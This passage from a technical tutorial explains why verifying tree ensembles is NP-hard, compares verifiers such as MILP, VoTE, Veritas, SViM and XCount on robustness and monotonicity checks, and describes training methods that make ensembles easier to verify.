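Rules about a single prediction, such as A, C and D, are simpler to enforce by checking the output. The software can run the model and intervene only when the prediction breaks the rule, so it blocks no acceptable predictions and needs no solver. Sato and colleagues prefer an input filter because it acts before the model runs, but boosted models run so fast that this saves little time. The ranges are probably more useful for showing engineers where a model fails and what training data to collect. Checking a single prediction can't enforce B, because B compares two inputs.

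Under specification A, the software could replace every prediction of spreading with "no" wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. If the rule is wrong for some type of soil, this would suppress correct warnings. Sending these cases to an engineer instead takes more time but keeps the warnings visible.

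## Why verification is hard and which algorithms scale

Kumar's solver took less than a second to check each requirement on an unconstrained XGBoost model of 100 trees, while Sato and colleagues needed nearly five hours to find every range of violating inputs in another 100-tree model. No known algorithm can quickly check even a single requirement on every tree ensemble, and finding one would resolve the open question of whether P equals NP. Current methods fail on different kinds of models.

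### One tree takes linear time

A verifier can check a single tree by visiting each leaf once. Suppose the lateral spreading model consisted only of tree 1, and the rule were again that it must never predict spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. Only the leaves worth −0.1 and 0.05 cover such sites, so the highest possible score is 0.05, and the tree violates the rule. Checking a tree with twice as many leaves of the same depth takes about twice as long.

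Chen and colleagues compute the minimal adversarial perturbation for a single tree. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so they measure the distance from the case to the box of every leaf that gives the other decision and take the smallest.

In an ensemble, the verifier has to find one input that reaches a suitable leaf in every tree. Each leaf it picks restricts the leaves it can still pick in the other trees, so good choices in the first ten trees may force a bad one in the eleventh.

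### From a logic puzzle to a tree ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an adversarial input for a tree ensemble is NP-complete, using a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses, each of which joins three conditions with "or". An example of a clause is "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. Chandra and colleagues give a version of the proof for glitches. Without the parts that concern glitches, it turns any formula into a tree ensemble as follows:

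1. Create one feature for each variable. A value above 0.5 means true, and any other value means false.
2. Create one tree of depth three for each clause, with an output of 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For the example, the tree tests a and returns 1 if it is true. Otherwise it tests b and returns 1 if it is false. Otherwise it tests c and returns 1 or 0.
3. Set the starting score to −(m − 0.5).

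If all m clauses are true, the score is 0.5 and the model predicts yes. If any clause is false, the score is −0.5 or lower. So the model predicts yes for some input exactly when the formula has a solution. Each tree is trivial to check by itself, and the difficulty comes entirely from the variables the clauses share.

This ensemble can be built quickly from a 3-SAT formula, so a fast verifier for tree ensembles would also solve 3-SAT quickly. It could then be used to quickly solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The search for a counterexample is itself in NP, because running the model once is enough to check one. No comparably short check is known for a claim that no counterexample exists, so a proof of safety can be far longer than a proof of a fault.

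In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes the computer-checked proof and the simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Anthropic published its own subexponential algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Verification is still NP-complete, because NP-completeness never relied on this hypothesis, but claims that verification must take exponential time have lost their support. The construction above turns n variables into n features, so the hypothesis would have ruled out any verifier whose worst-case time is subexponential in the number of features. Such a verifier is now conceivable, but the new 3-SAT algorithms don't directly provide one, because translating an ensemble into 3-SAT requires extra variables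 for the thresholds and for adding the leaf values, which could cancel the gain.

### Shallow trees can be hard too

Chandra and colleagues' glitch proof needs trees of depth four. As their extra feature increases, it turns the clause trees on, off and on again, so the score goes from m to 0 and back to m only if the formula has a solution.

If every tree has only one test, finding the highest score is easy because the verifier can choose the best value of each feature separately. Checking sensitivity is still hard. Varshney and colleagues prove this with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11. Each number gets a one-test tree that adds either the number or 0 to the score. One more tree tests a new feature f and adds either −11.5 or −10.5.

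The numbers 3 and 8 add up to 11, so for some input, changing f alone moves the score from −0.5 to 0.5 and reverses the decision. Any other total is at least 1 away from the target, so changing f can't reverse the decision. A program that checks sensitivity to f therefore solves the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

This kind of hardness depends on leaf values with many digits. A program can go through the features one at a time and list all the totals that the one-test trees can produce. If a team rounds leaf values to three decimals and the totals stay between −10 and 10, the list has at most 20,001 entries. Varshney and colleagues also show that the check for one-test trees takes polynomial time if the number of features that must stay fixed is bounded.

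### Why simple bounds fail

The easiest way to bound an ensemble's score is to add up the highest value that each tree can give. To see how this can fail, add a third tree to the two-tree model. It gives −0.15 where shaking is below 0.42 g and −0.3 otherwise. For groundwater deeper than 5 metres, the model has four possible outputs:

| Shaking p | Distance l | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
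| below 0.42 | below 1.0 | −0.10 | 0.20 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| below 0.42 | 1.0 or more | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| 0.42 or more | below 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| 0.42 or more | 1.0 or more | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Each tree's own maximum | | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.10 |

The true maximum is −0.05, so the model never predicts spreading there and the rule holds. The simple bound is 0.10, which is above zero, so it can't prove the rule. It combines tree 1's leaf for strong shaking with tree 3's leaf for weak shaking, but one earthquake can't produce both at the same site.

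A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. The simple bound is sound because the real score can't exceed the sum of the maximums, but it isn't complete.

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* tested this bound on the requirement that every predicted probability lie between 0 and 1. Random forests passed within a fraction of a second, since each tree returns a probability and an average of probabilities is also between 0 and 1. For boosted trees the bound was too loose, and an exact check of 25 trees with depth 15 took 8,750 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours. An engineer could have skipped the exact check because these models end with a softmax, a formula that always returns positive numbers adding up to 1, which guarantees the requirement apart from rounding errors.

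### Mixed-integer linear programming

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) finds the highest or lowest value of a linear formula when some of its variables must be whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues were the first to use it for tree ensembles. The encoding has a variable for each distinct threshold, equal to 1 if the feature is below the threshold and 0 otherwise, and a variable between 0 and 1 for each leaf. Linear constraints then describe the trees:

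- Thresholds on the same feature stay in order, so an input below 1.0 is also below 2.5.
- The leaf variables in each tree add up to 1.
- A leaf variable can equal 1 only if every test on the path to that leaf has the right result.

In the three-tree example, let u be 1 if shaking is below 0.42 and v be 1 if the river bank is less than a kilometre away. With groundwater deeper than 5 metres, the score is

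$$(0.05-0.15u)+(-0.3+0.5v)+(-0.3+0.15u)=-0.55+0.5v$$

The terms with u cancel because trees 1 and 3 have to use the same value of u. The highest score is −0.05, at v = 1.

A solver usually starts by letting the whole-number variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. The highest score in this relaxed problem is an upper bound on the true maximum. Here the bound is already −0.05, so the proof is complete. If it were above zero, the solver would pick a variable with a fractional value, solve the problem once with it set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and discard any branch whose bound is low enough. In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with each variable.

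MILP is sound and complete, except that common solvers allow small numerical errors, so their results can't be trusted when a score is extremely close to the limit. Urban and Miné point out that the encoding grows only linearly with the size of the ensemble, but solving it can take prohibitively long with many trees or features.

Verification time also depends on the property being checked. A sensitivity check, like Kumar's check of monotonicity, needs two copies of the model. Varshney and colleagues found that a plain MILP encoding of this check was slower than the earlier tool of Ahmad and colleagues, which translates the problem into linear constraints on true-or-false variables only. They sped up the MILP encoding by adding constraints that the solver would otherwise have to derive from the existing ones. If no test on the path to a leaf involves the features that may change, either both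 inputs reach that leaf or neither does, so the difference between the two scores comes only from the remaining leaves.

The original two-tree model shows how much work this can save. Tree 1 never tests distance, so changing the distance can move the score only through tree 2, by at most 0.5. Moving the probability from 57% to 43% would require a score change of 0.56. The model therefore can't be sensitive to distance at that gap, and the solver can prove this without checking any combination of groundwater and shaking.

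SViM, a tool by Varshney and colleagues, was on average about five times as fast as Ahmad and colleagues' tool and eight times as fast as plain MILP. The comparison covered 1,103 checks of yes-or-no models, leaving out those that took less than a second. With a limit of one hour per check, SViM never timed out, while the other two timed out 205 and 153 times. SViM also got faster when more features could change at once, because fewer features then had to match and the search space was smaller.

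Chandra and colleagues searched for glitches with both MILP and Z3, the SMT solver Kumar used. On a diabetes model with 20 trees, MILP took an average of 0.78 seconds per feature and Z3 took 1,149 seconds. On two models with 60 trees, MILP settled all 22 features, while Z3 settled none within 5,000 seconds per feature. Kumar's checks were much easier for Z3 because most of them concerned a single input with four features, while a glitch involves three inputs.

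### Cliques of compatible leaves

Chen and colleagues turn the problem into a search on a graph. Each leaf is a point, and a line connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all connected to one another. A clique with one leaf from each tree corresponds to a real input, because if every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all of them share a common region. This is true of intervals on a line, since the highest lower limit is below the lowest upper limit, and a box is one interval for each feature. The ensemble's highest score is the highest total leaf value among these cliques.

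For large ensembles, the method divides the trees into small groups and lists the cliques within each group. It then treats each group as a single larger tree and repeats the process. At any stage, the sum of the groups' maximums is a sound upper bound, so Urban and Miné note that users can stop the algorithm at any time and still get a lower bound on robustness, meaning a distance within which no change to the input can reverse the decision. If the algorithm runs until only one group is left, the answer is exact.

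Whether an early bound is useful can depend on how the trees are grouped. In the three-tree example, grouping trees 1 and 3 gives two compatible pairs, each summing to −0.25, and adding tree 2's maximum of 0.20 gives the exact answer of −0.05. Grouping trees 1 and 2 instead gives a maximum of 0.25, and adding tree 3's −0.15 brings back the useless bound of 0.10. It is therefore better to group trees that test the same features. The method runs out of time or memory when most leaves are compatible, because the groups then contain nearly every combination.

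### Abstract interpretation and enumeration of boxes

Abstract interpretation runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once. Silva, a tool that Francesco Ranzato and Marco Zanella published in 2020, represents the set as a box. It finds the leaves that inputs in the box can reach, and from them the range of possible outputs. For the three-tree model with deep groundwater, adding the trees' output ranges gives a score between −0.70 and 0.10, which is sound but inconclusive. Splitting the box at a shaking of 0.42 g lowers the upper limit to −0.05 in both halves, which proves the rule. Every test in a tree cuts a box into two smaller boxes, so splitting loses no precision. The method is therefore complete for requirements about box-shaped regions, such as robustness in L∞ distance. A box can't exactly represent other regions, such as all inputs within a given straight-line distance.

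VoTE, the tool described in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, lists the boxes of the model one by one. It starts with all allowed inputs and follows the first tree to a leaf, which narrows the box. It then takes the smaller box through each remaining tree in turn. If no input satisfies all the tests so far, VoTE drops that path and every continuation. After the last tree, it compares the total output with the requirement and stops at the first violation. In the three-tree example with deep groundwater, eight combinations of leaves are left, and VoTE drops the four that require shaking to be both weak and strong.

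Because VoTE computes the exact output on each box, it can check almost any requirement, including ones that are awkward to write as linear constraints. At each test, VoTE follows the branch with the smaller box first, so it tends to find impossible combinations early. This order made it up to 12 times as fast as always taking the left branch first.

VoTE's running time depends heavily on the number of features. Its developers first tested it on a simulated problem, predicting from six features whether two vehicles will collide. VoTE needed 511 seconds to check a boosted model with 25 trees of depth 15 around 3,000 test cases. The model was 96% accurate, but its answer stayed correct for only 34% of the cases when each feature could change by up to 0.05. The other test used images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. VoTE listed all the boxes for four trees of depth ten, but the developers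 stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours. With more pixels to choose from, the trees share fewer features, so VoTE can drop fewer combinations.

VoTE could still check 300 boosted trees on the digit images when its developers allowed changes only within a five-by-five-pixel patch, which they moved across the image. The result covers changes confined to one such patch, such as a smudge, but not small changes scattered across the whole image.

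### Search with improving bounds

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* introduced Veritas, which keeps a list of partial combinations of leaves, with leaves chosen for some trees but not yet for others. For each combination, it adds the values of the chosen leaves to the highest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. This total is an upper bound on the score of any input that fits the combination. At each step, Veritas extends the combination with the highest total by one tree and updates the list.

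In the three-tree example with deep groundwater, the search starts with a total of 0.10. It then extends the empty combination with the two possible leaves of tree 1:

- The leaf for strong shaking is worth 0.05. Tree 2 can still give 0.20, but tree 3 can now give only −0.30, so the total is −0.05.
- The leaf for weak shaking is worth −0.10. The other trees can give 0.20 and −0.15, so the total is again −0.05.

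After this one step, no combination has a total above −0.05, which proves the rule. On larger models, the highest total in the list falls gradually and is always a sound upper bound. Veritas also searches for complete combinations, which correspond to real inputs and give a lower bound on the maximum. If the upper bound falls to zero or below, the requirement holds. If the lower bound rises above zero, Veritas has found a counterexample. If the two bounds meet, for example at 1.7, that value is the maximum.

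The 2020 tests used random problems on four datasets, with trees of depth three to eight, and measured how often the search finished and how large a gap remained when it didn't. This kind of search can run out of memory when many combinations have nearly equal totals, because it has to keep them all. It may also work better for some questions than others. Varshney and colleagues describe Veritas as the state of the art for robustness, but when they adapted it to check sensitivity in models with more than two classes, it timed out on all but two of their instances.

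The next table compares the guarantees. Completeness here assumes unlimited time and memory.

| Method | Sound | Complete | What remains useful if it stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of each tree's maximum | yes | no | Not applicable, because it finishes almost at once |
| MILP | yes, within numerical tolerance | yes, within numerical tolerance | An upper bound and the best input found |
| Cliques of leaves | yes | yes, once all groups are merged | An upper bound |
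| Abstract interpretation with boxes (Silva) | yes | yes, for box-shaped regions | Proofs for the boxes already cleared |
| Enumeration of boxes (VoTE) | yes | yes | Proofs for the boxes already visited |
| Search with improving bounds (Veritas) | yes | yes | An upper and a lower bound |

### How large a model they can check

Reports of the largest model a tool can handle often combine the tree count of one model with the depth of another. Varshney and colleagues mention ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8 in their abstract, but their 800-tree models had an average depth of 4 or 5, and their models with depth 8 had 60 trees. Chandra and colleagues give 1,000 trees and depth 8 as the limits of their glitch search tool, Vikriti, but their 1,000-tree models had depths of 4 and 5, and no model with depth 8 had more than 302 trees. The table lists combinations that the researchers tested.

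| Tool | Question | Trees | Depth | Features | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoTE | Robustness around 3,000 test cases | 25 | 15 | 6 | none given | Finished in 511 s |
| VoTE | Robustness to changes in one small patch | 300 | 5 | 784 | none given | Finished in 1,551 s |
| VoTE | List of all boxes | 5 | 10 | 784 | stopped at 72 hours | Unfinished |
| Vikriti | Glitches in one feature | 1,000 | 4 | 357 | 5,000 s per feature | Settled 355 of 357 features |
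| Vikriti | Glitches in one feature | 302 | 8 | 16 | 5,000 s per feature | Settled all 16 features |
| Vikriti | Largest glitch in the model | 700 | 5 | 3 | 5,000 s | Finished in 3,656 s |
| SViM | Sensitivity to one feature | 800 | 4–5 on average | 20 | 3,600 s per check | No timeouts |

These results come from different questions, computers and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the tools. But they show that the number of trees is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. Vikriti found the largest glitch in a heart failure model with 700 trees and three features, but it timed out on a breast cancer model with only 60 trees and 22 features. It also timed out on both models with 1,000 trees.

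Even together, the number of trees and the maximum depth can be a misleading guide to how long verification will take. The VoTE developers trained two random forests on the collision data, adding noisy copies of the cases for the second. Each forest had 25 trees and a maximum depth of 20. Checking the first took 42 minutes, and checking the second took nearly 15 hours. The developers think this is because many branches in the first forest ended well before the maximum depth. Reporting the number of leaves would therefore be more informative.

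The total running time can also be large even when each check has a time limit. For the 1,000-tree model in the table, the finished searches took an average of 216 seconds, so running all 357 in sequence would take about a day. For the version trained to be robust, the average was 2,195 seconds and 21 searches timed out, which comes to about ten days. Local searches are much faster. When Chandra and colleagues searched for glitches only in a small neighbourhood of a test case, each search took less than a second, because most of the trees' thresholds lie outside such a neighbourhood and the outcomes of those comparisons are fixed.

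### Comparison with neural networks

Verifying ReLU neural networks is also NP-complete, so trees have no advantage in the worst case. Their practical advantage is that they divide the input space into simpler pieces. Each piece is a box with a constant output, and the verifier can check whether a box contains any input by comparing the ends of intervals. A ReLU network's pieces can have borders at any angle, and the output varies within each piece. Checking whether one of these pieces contains any input requires solving a system of linear inequalities.

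Earlier work reviewed in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* gives an idea of how much harder neural networks were to verify than trees in 2019. One group had verified an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 units in six layers, which was a notable success. Another had trained a network to play the video game Pong, extracted a single decision tree from it and verified the tree within seconds. Tools for verifying networks have improved a lot since then. The paper also noted that no established benchmark compared different kinds of models on both accuracy and ease of verification. Without one, it is hard to say how much accuracy a team would lose by choosing a model that is easier to verify.

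### Counting sensitive regions

XCount, the tool that Naik and colleagues used to compare the census models, estimates how many sensitive regions a model has instead of stopping at the first sensitive pair of inputs. Counting is usually harder than finding one example because the program has to account for every region.

XCount splits the problem by fixing which feature is allowed to change. Suppose that feature is groundwater in the two-tree model, and the score must change by more than 0.43. Groundwater has one threshold, so XCount compares shallow with deep. Tree 2 does not test groundwater, so its contribution cancels out. Tree 1's output changes by 0.40 where shaking is weak and by 0.45 where it is strong, so only boxes with strong shaking qualify. In those boxes the river bank can be near or far and the groundwater shallow or deep, so the count is four of the eight boxes.

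For larger models, XCount stores the difference between the two versions as a decision diagram, a graph that merges identical parts of a tree so that each is kept in memory only once. It computes the difference one tree at a time and adds the results, because a diagram of the whole ensemble would quickly fill the memory.

With more than one threshold, the subproblems overlap. If a feature can be low, medium or high, a region with a medium value may be sensitive both to a move down and to a move up, and adding the two counts would count it twice. XCount avoids this by keeping a random sample of the regions found so far. Before it adds regions from a new subproblem, it removes any sampled regions that also belong to that subproblem. When the sample gets too large, XCount discards about half of it at random and halves the sampling rate. If the sample ends with 6,000 regions at a rate of 1 in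 1,024, the estimate is about 6.1 million regions.

With the settings used in the tests, Naik and colleagues prove that the estimate has at least a 90% probability of being within 10% of the true count. The uncertainty comes from the tool's random sampling, so repeating the run with new random numbers would reduce the risk of a bad estimate. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive in at most 1% of its regions. An estimate of 0.8% would pass, because the true share would be at most 0.89%, but an estimate of 0.95% would be inconclusive, because the true share could be almost 1.06%.

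For a rule that allows no sensitive regions at all, a yes-or-no tool such as SViM is a better choice than the estimate. The published algorithm draws a random number of regions from each subproblem, even before the sample is too large. If only one subproblem contains a region, and it contains just one, the algorithm draws none about 37% of the time. The proof of the 10% guarantee also appears to depend on the count being large enough for the sampling to average out.

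Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 instances from ten datasets, using models with 10 to 100 trees and depths of three to six. Each run had 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory.

| Method | Instances solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 | 49% |
| Ganak, a general exact counter | 721 | 23% |
| ApproxMC, a general approximate counter | 579 | 18% |
| One decision diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 | 5% |

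XCount solved more than twice as many instances as the next best method, but it still failed on about half of them. On models with more than 400 distinct thresholds, it finished less than half of the time. Where Ganak could provide the exact count, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it. The comparison excludes models that were too hard for Ganak, so the evidence for XCount's accuracy on larger models is the mathematical proof. These figures come from the final 2026 version of Naik and colleagues' paper at CAV, a leading verification conference, so they show roughly what counting can do today.

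### What a timeout means for a safety argument

A timeout leaves the requirement undecided. The solver may have been about to find a counterexample or about to finish a proof, and the time spent doesn't show which. An engineer can't report the requirement as met, but a method that keeps an upper bound may still have proved something useful. If a search on the three-tree model stopped at its initial bound of 0.10, it would have proved that the predicted probability never exceeds 52.5% where groundwater is deep. A system that issues warnings only above 60% would therefore never issue one there.

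The checks that finish are also a biased sample. A feature with hundreds of thresholds usually takes longer to verify than one with three, and it has more places where a fault can occur. If a team checks 20 features, proves 15 of them safe and runs out of time on five, it can infer little about those five from the 15 successes. A test report should list the unfinished checks, along with the time limit, the computer used and any bounds obtained.

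Random testing gives a weaker guarantee than formal verification. If three million random inputs contain no violation, a team can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million inputs drawn the same way would violate the requirement. This may be enough for measurement errors with a well-known distribution, but it gives no protection against an attacker who searches for the remaining violations, or against a new group of patients who happen to fall among them. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* similarly warns that random tests of robustness may be unacceptable in a safety case unless someone can establish mathematically how the samples relate to the required property.

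Splitting a verification question into smaller ones often works better than allowing more time. For the robustly trained model with 1,000 trees, Chandra and colleagues' search for a glitch in any feature timed out after 5,000 seconds, but separate searches found glitches in more than 250 features. A team can also divide the input space, as the split at 0.42 g did in the three-tree example, and prove the requirement for as many parts as possible. It can then state the range of inputs for which the requirement holds and record the rest as unverified.

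## Training ensembles that are easier to verify

If verification keeps timing out, a team can change the model instead of the verifier. Verification is hard mainly because trees share features, and some training methods reduce this sharing. Others build a property into every tree, so that a short calculation can replace the search for violations. Each method excludes some functions that might have fitted the data better.

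### Monotone constraints inside a tree

Suppose a team requires that stronger shaking never lower the score. For each candidate threshold on shaking, the software computes the values of the two new leaves, then discards the candidate if the leaf for weaker shaking has the higher value. In the earlier example of twenty cases, the group with eight positives had a leaf value of 0.857 and the group with two positives had −0.857. If the group with eight positives has the weaker shaking, the software discards the split, however large its gain.

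XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* warns that enforcing a monotonic constraint can eliminate every candidate split and leave trees shallower than necessary. Grouping the feature's values into more bins provides more candidates. In trees whose leaves hold several outputs, XGBoost gives both leaves of a split the same value if their order would violate the constraint.

Checking each split by itself is not enough to make a tree monotonic. Suppose a split on shaking gives 0.3 for weak shaking and 0.6 for strong shaking. A later split on groundwater could divide the weak-shaking group and give one part 0.7. The output for a site in that part would then fall from 0.7 to 0.6 as shaking increased. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) describes how LightGBM prevented this. It used the midpoint of the two values,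 0.45, as an upper limit for every later leaf on the weak-shaking side and a lower limit for every later leaf on the strong-shaking side.

These limits make the whole tree monotone. Two sites that differ only in shaking follow the same path until a test on shaking separates them. The site with weaker shaking can then only reach leaves worth 0.45 or less, and the other site only leaves worth 0.45 or more. Since no tree's output falls as shaking increases, the score and the probability can't fall either.

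The midpoint rule is stricter than necessary. In an example by Auguste and colleagues, restated here for lateral spreading, the strong-shaking group splits into leaves of 0.5 for deep groundwater and 0.8 for shallow groundwater. Sites with weak shaking and shallow groundwater have a true value of 0.7, but the midpoint rule caps them at 0.45. A looser rule caps them at the lowest leaf on the strong-shaking side, which is 0.5. The loosest rule compares only leaves that a change in shaking can connect. If shaking increases, a site with shallow groundwater can only move to the 0.8 leaf, so this rule allows the correct value of 0.7.

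Constrained splits near the top of a tree limit the most leaves, so Auguste and colleagues also reduce the gain assigned to these splits. On census data with constraints on age, education and working hours, their best method lowered the loss by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% near the best number of boosting rounds. LightGBM has since added both looser rules as options.

### A direction but not a level

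No set of direction rules can guarantee that the score stays below zero where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. Adding 10 to every score, for example, leaves a monotone model monotone but makes it predict spreading almost everywhere. Kumar's constrained models all violated the groundwater requirement.

Constraints make such a rule much easier to check. If every feature is constrained, as in the fully constrained EBM, one prediction with every feature at its worst allowed value gives the highest possible score. Kumar's constrained XGBoost model left only slope unconstrained, so an engineer could set the other three features to their worst allowed values and run the model once for each interval between slope thresholds, without a solver.

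The engineer can use the same calculation to repair the model. If the highest score beyond 5 metres is 0.4, the engineer can add a one-split tree that subtracts 0.4 there. The rule then holds, predictions for shallower groundwater stay the same, and the score still decreases with groundwater depth because the new step goes down.

A monotonicity constraint only covers changes in its own feature while all others stay fixed. Suppose a table contains both the peak acceleration and the peak velocity of the ground, and the team constrains only acceleration. The model can then learn to predict lower risk at higher velocity. A stronger earthquake usually raises both measurements, so the predicted risk can still fall.

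### Smaller models, one-split trees and EBMs

The simplest way to speed up verification is to train fewer or shallower trees. Gerlach and colleagues found that verification time for random forests grew roughly exponentially with both depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made verification ten to over a thousand times faster. Making a model smaller doesn't guarantee that it has the desired properties, but a solver is more likely to finish checking it.

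If every tree has only one split, a verifier can treat each feature separately. When each feature can change by at most ε, it finds the worst change in each one and adds up the effects, which gives the exact lowest score. However, the model can't learn that shaking matters more where groundwater is shallow, because no tree tests both.

An EBM allows such interactions, but only between pairs of features. With d features, its score is

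$$s(x)=c+\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_i(x_i)+\sum_{1\le i<j\le d}t_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here c is a constant, each u_i is a curve for one feature, and each t_ij is a table for a pair of features. Training cycles through the features many times. At each step it fits a small update to the current errors using one feature alone, and adds that update to the feature's curve. After fitting the curves, it fits the tables to the remaining errors. An engineer can plot every curve and table and see what each adds to the score. In Kumar's unconstrained EBM, the curve for shaking had 272 segments that went against the expected direction.

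The pair tables can also reverse an effect, so the score can fall even where the shaking curve rises. A program can check for this quickly and exactly. When shaking crosses a threshold, the score changes by the step in the shaking curve plus the steps in the tables that pair shaking with groundwater, distance and slope. Each table has a different second feature, so the program can pick the worst value of each feature separately and add up the steps. If the total isn't negative at any threshold, the model is monotone in shaking.

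Rules about the level of the score are harder to check because they involve all the tables at once, and the best groundwater value for one table may be a bad one for another. Kumar's 22-minute check was for a rule of this kind.

### Spacing the thresholds

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, keep ordinary trees but stop them from interfering with one another when an input changes slightly. They call the result a large-spread ensemble. If each feature can change by at most k, the model must satisfy

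$$|v-v'|>2k$$

for any two thresholds v and v′ on the same feature in different trees. Thresholds within one tree can be as close as training makes them.

A feature with value x can move between x − k and x + k, a range of width 2k. Two thresholds more than 2k apart can't both lie in that range, so changing one feature can affect at most one tree. An attacker can therefore push each tree to its worst reachable leaf without changing the other trees' outputs. This makes the sum of the trees' worst values exact for a large-spread ensemble. The same sum gave a useless bound for the three-tree model because two of its trees tested shaking at the same threshold.

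When the limit applies to the largest change in any one feature (the L∞ distance), the check has four steps:

1. In each tree, find all the leaves the case can reach if every feature changes by at most k.
2. Among these, choose the leaf that moves the score furthest toward the wrong decision.
3. Add up these movements over all the trees.
4. Compare the resulting score with the decision threshold. If the decision is still correct, the model is robust for this case.

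Verification time is proportional to the number of nodes in the model. The two-tree model meets the spacing condition for any k because its trees share no features. Suppose a site has groundwater at 3 metres, shaking of 0.45 g, a river bank 0.95 kilometres away and a score of 0.25. With k = 0.04, shaking can fall below 0.42, which lowers tree 1 by 0.15, but the distance can't reach 1.0. The score therefore can't fall below 0.10, and the decision can't change. With k = 0.1, the distance can also cross its threshold, which lowers the score by another 0.50 and reverses the decision.

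### Why a shared budget is harder

The L1 distance adds up the changes in all the features, so an attacker has to divide a fixed total among them. At the same site, crossing the shaking threshold requires a change of just over 0.03 and lowers the score by 0.15. Crossing the distance threshold requires a change of 0.05 and lowers it by 0.50. An attacker limited to a total change of 0.06 can cross only one of these and should choose the distance threshold. With hundreds of trees, choosing which thresholds to cross becomes the knapsack problem of finding the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

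Calzavara and colleagues use the subset-sum puzzle to prove that the problem remains NP-hard. In the earlier example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, each number becomes a one-split tree on its own feature. Switching on a tree adds its number to the score and uses slightly less than that number from the attacker's budget. An attacker with a budget of 11 who has to raise the score by 11 can succeed only by finding numbers that add up to exactly 11.

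The paper states the same result for L0, which counts the features that change. But raising the budget above the number of features has no effect, so the paper's algorithm solves the L0 case in polynomial time. For the other distances, the algorithm rounds perturbation sizes to a grid and builds a table of the most damage an attack can do within each budget. It rounds the sizes down and the budget up, so it may raise a false alarm but never misses an attack.

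### Training and testing large-spread ensembles

Calzavara and colleagues changed LightGBM so that once a tree splits a feature at a threshold, later trees can't split that feature within 2k of it. Training may run out of allowed splits and stop. For a feature scaled from 0 to 1 and k = 0.015, at most 34 trees can test that feature. With a four-feature table like Kumar's, at most 34 trees could each test all four features. For L0, a changed feature can take any value, so no two trees may share a feature.

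The main tests used images of T-shirts and dresses, images of the digits 2 and 6, and a table of web spam. These datasets have 254 to 784 features. The next table gives the results for the largest change tested under each distance. "Robust" is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly before and after any allowed change. Ranges appear where the verifier for ordinary models exceeded its limit of ten seconds per case. The times are for 500 cases, using models of equal size.

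| Data | Allowed change | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread | Seconds, ordinary | Seconds, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | L∞, 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.47–0.89 | 0.88 | 3,448 | 4 |
| Digits | L∞, 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75–0.95 | 0.97 | 3 | 3 |
| Web spam | L∞, 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61–0.97 | 0.96 | 2,142 | 4 |
| Clothing | L1, 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 39 | 4 |
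| Digits | L1, 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.84 | 46 | 4 |
| Web spam | L1, 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.96 | not settled | 0.89 | 424 | 5 |
| Clothing | L0, 3 features | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 23 | 1 |
| Digits | L0, 3 features | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.65 | 0.96 | 23 | 1 |
| Web spam | L0, 3 features | 0.99 | 0.96 | not settled | 0.79 | 902 | 2 |

For L∞, the spacing condition did not measurably reduce accuracy. Verification was hundreds of times faster on two of the datasets, but it was no faster on the digits, and at the smallest limit it was slower (13 seconds compared with 1). Large-spread models were clearly more robust only on the digits under L∞ and L0. The large gain for L0 makes sense because changing three pixels can affect at most three trees.

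The loss in accuracy was at most two percentage points even on two Twitter spam tables with only 15 and 25 features, where having fewer features might have made it larger. Calzavara and colleagues proved, for every test case, that changing any one feature that spammers can cheaply fake moves the score by no more than a set amount. The proofs took 12 seconds for 63,401 cases. At that speed, a system could check each new case as it arrives and send it to a person if a small change could reverse the decision.

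The spacing condition also prevents two trees from jointly producing a glitch narrower than 2k, although a single tree still could. It has little effect on a rule such as Kumar's about deep groundwater, which covers a wide region where many trees test the same features.

### Robust split selection

Ordinary training chooses splits without considering how close the cases lie to the threshold. Suppose a split puts ten negative cases on the left and ten positive cases on the right. With the earlier settings (λ = 1, γ = 0 and every current probability at 50%), its gain is 7.14. But if six cases on each side lie within ε of the threshold, an attacker could move five from each side to the other. Each side would then hold five positives and five negatives, and the gain would be zero.

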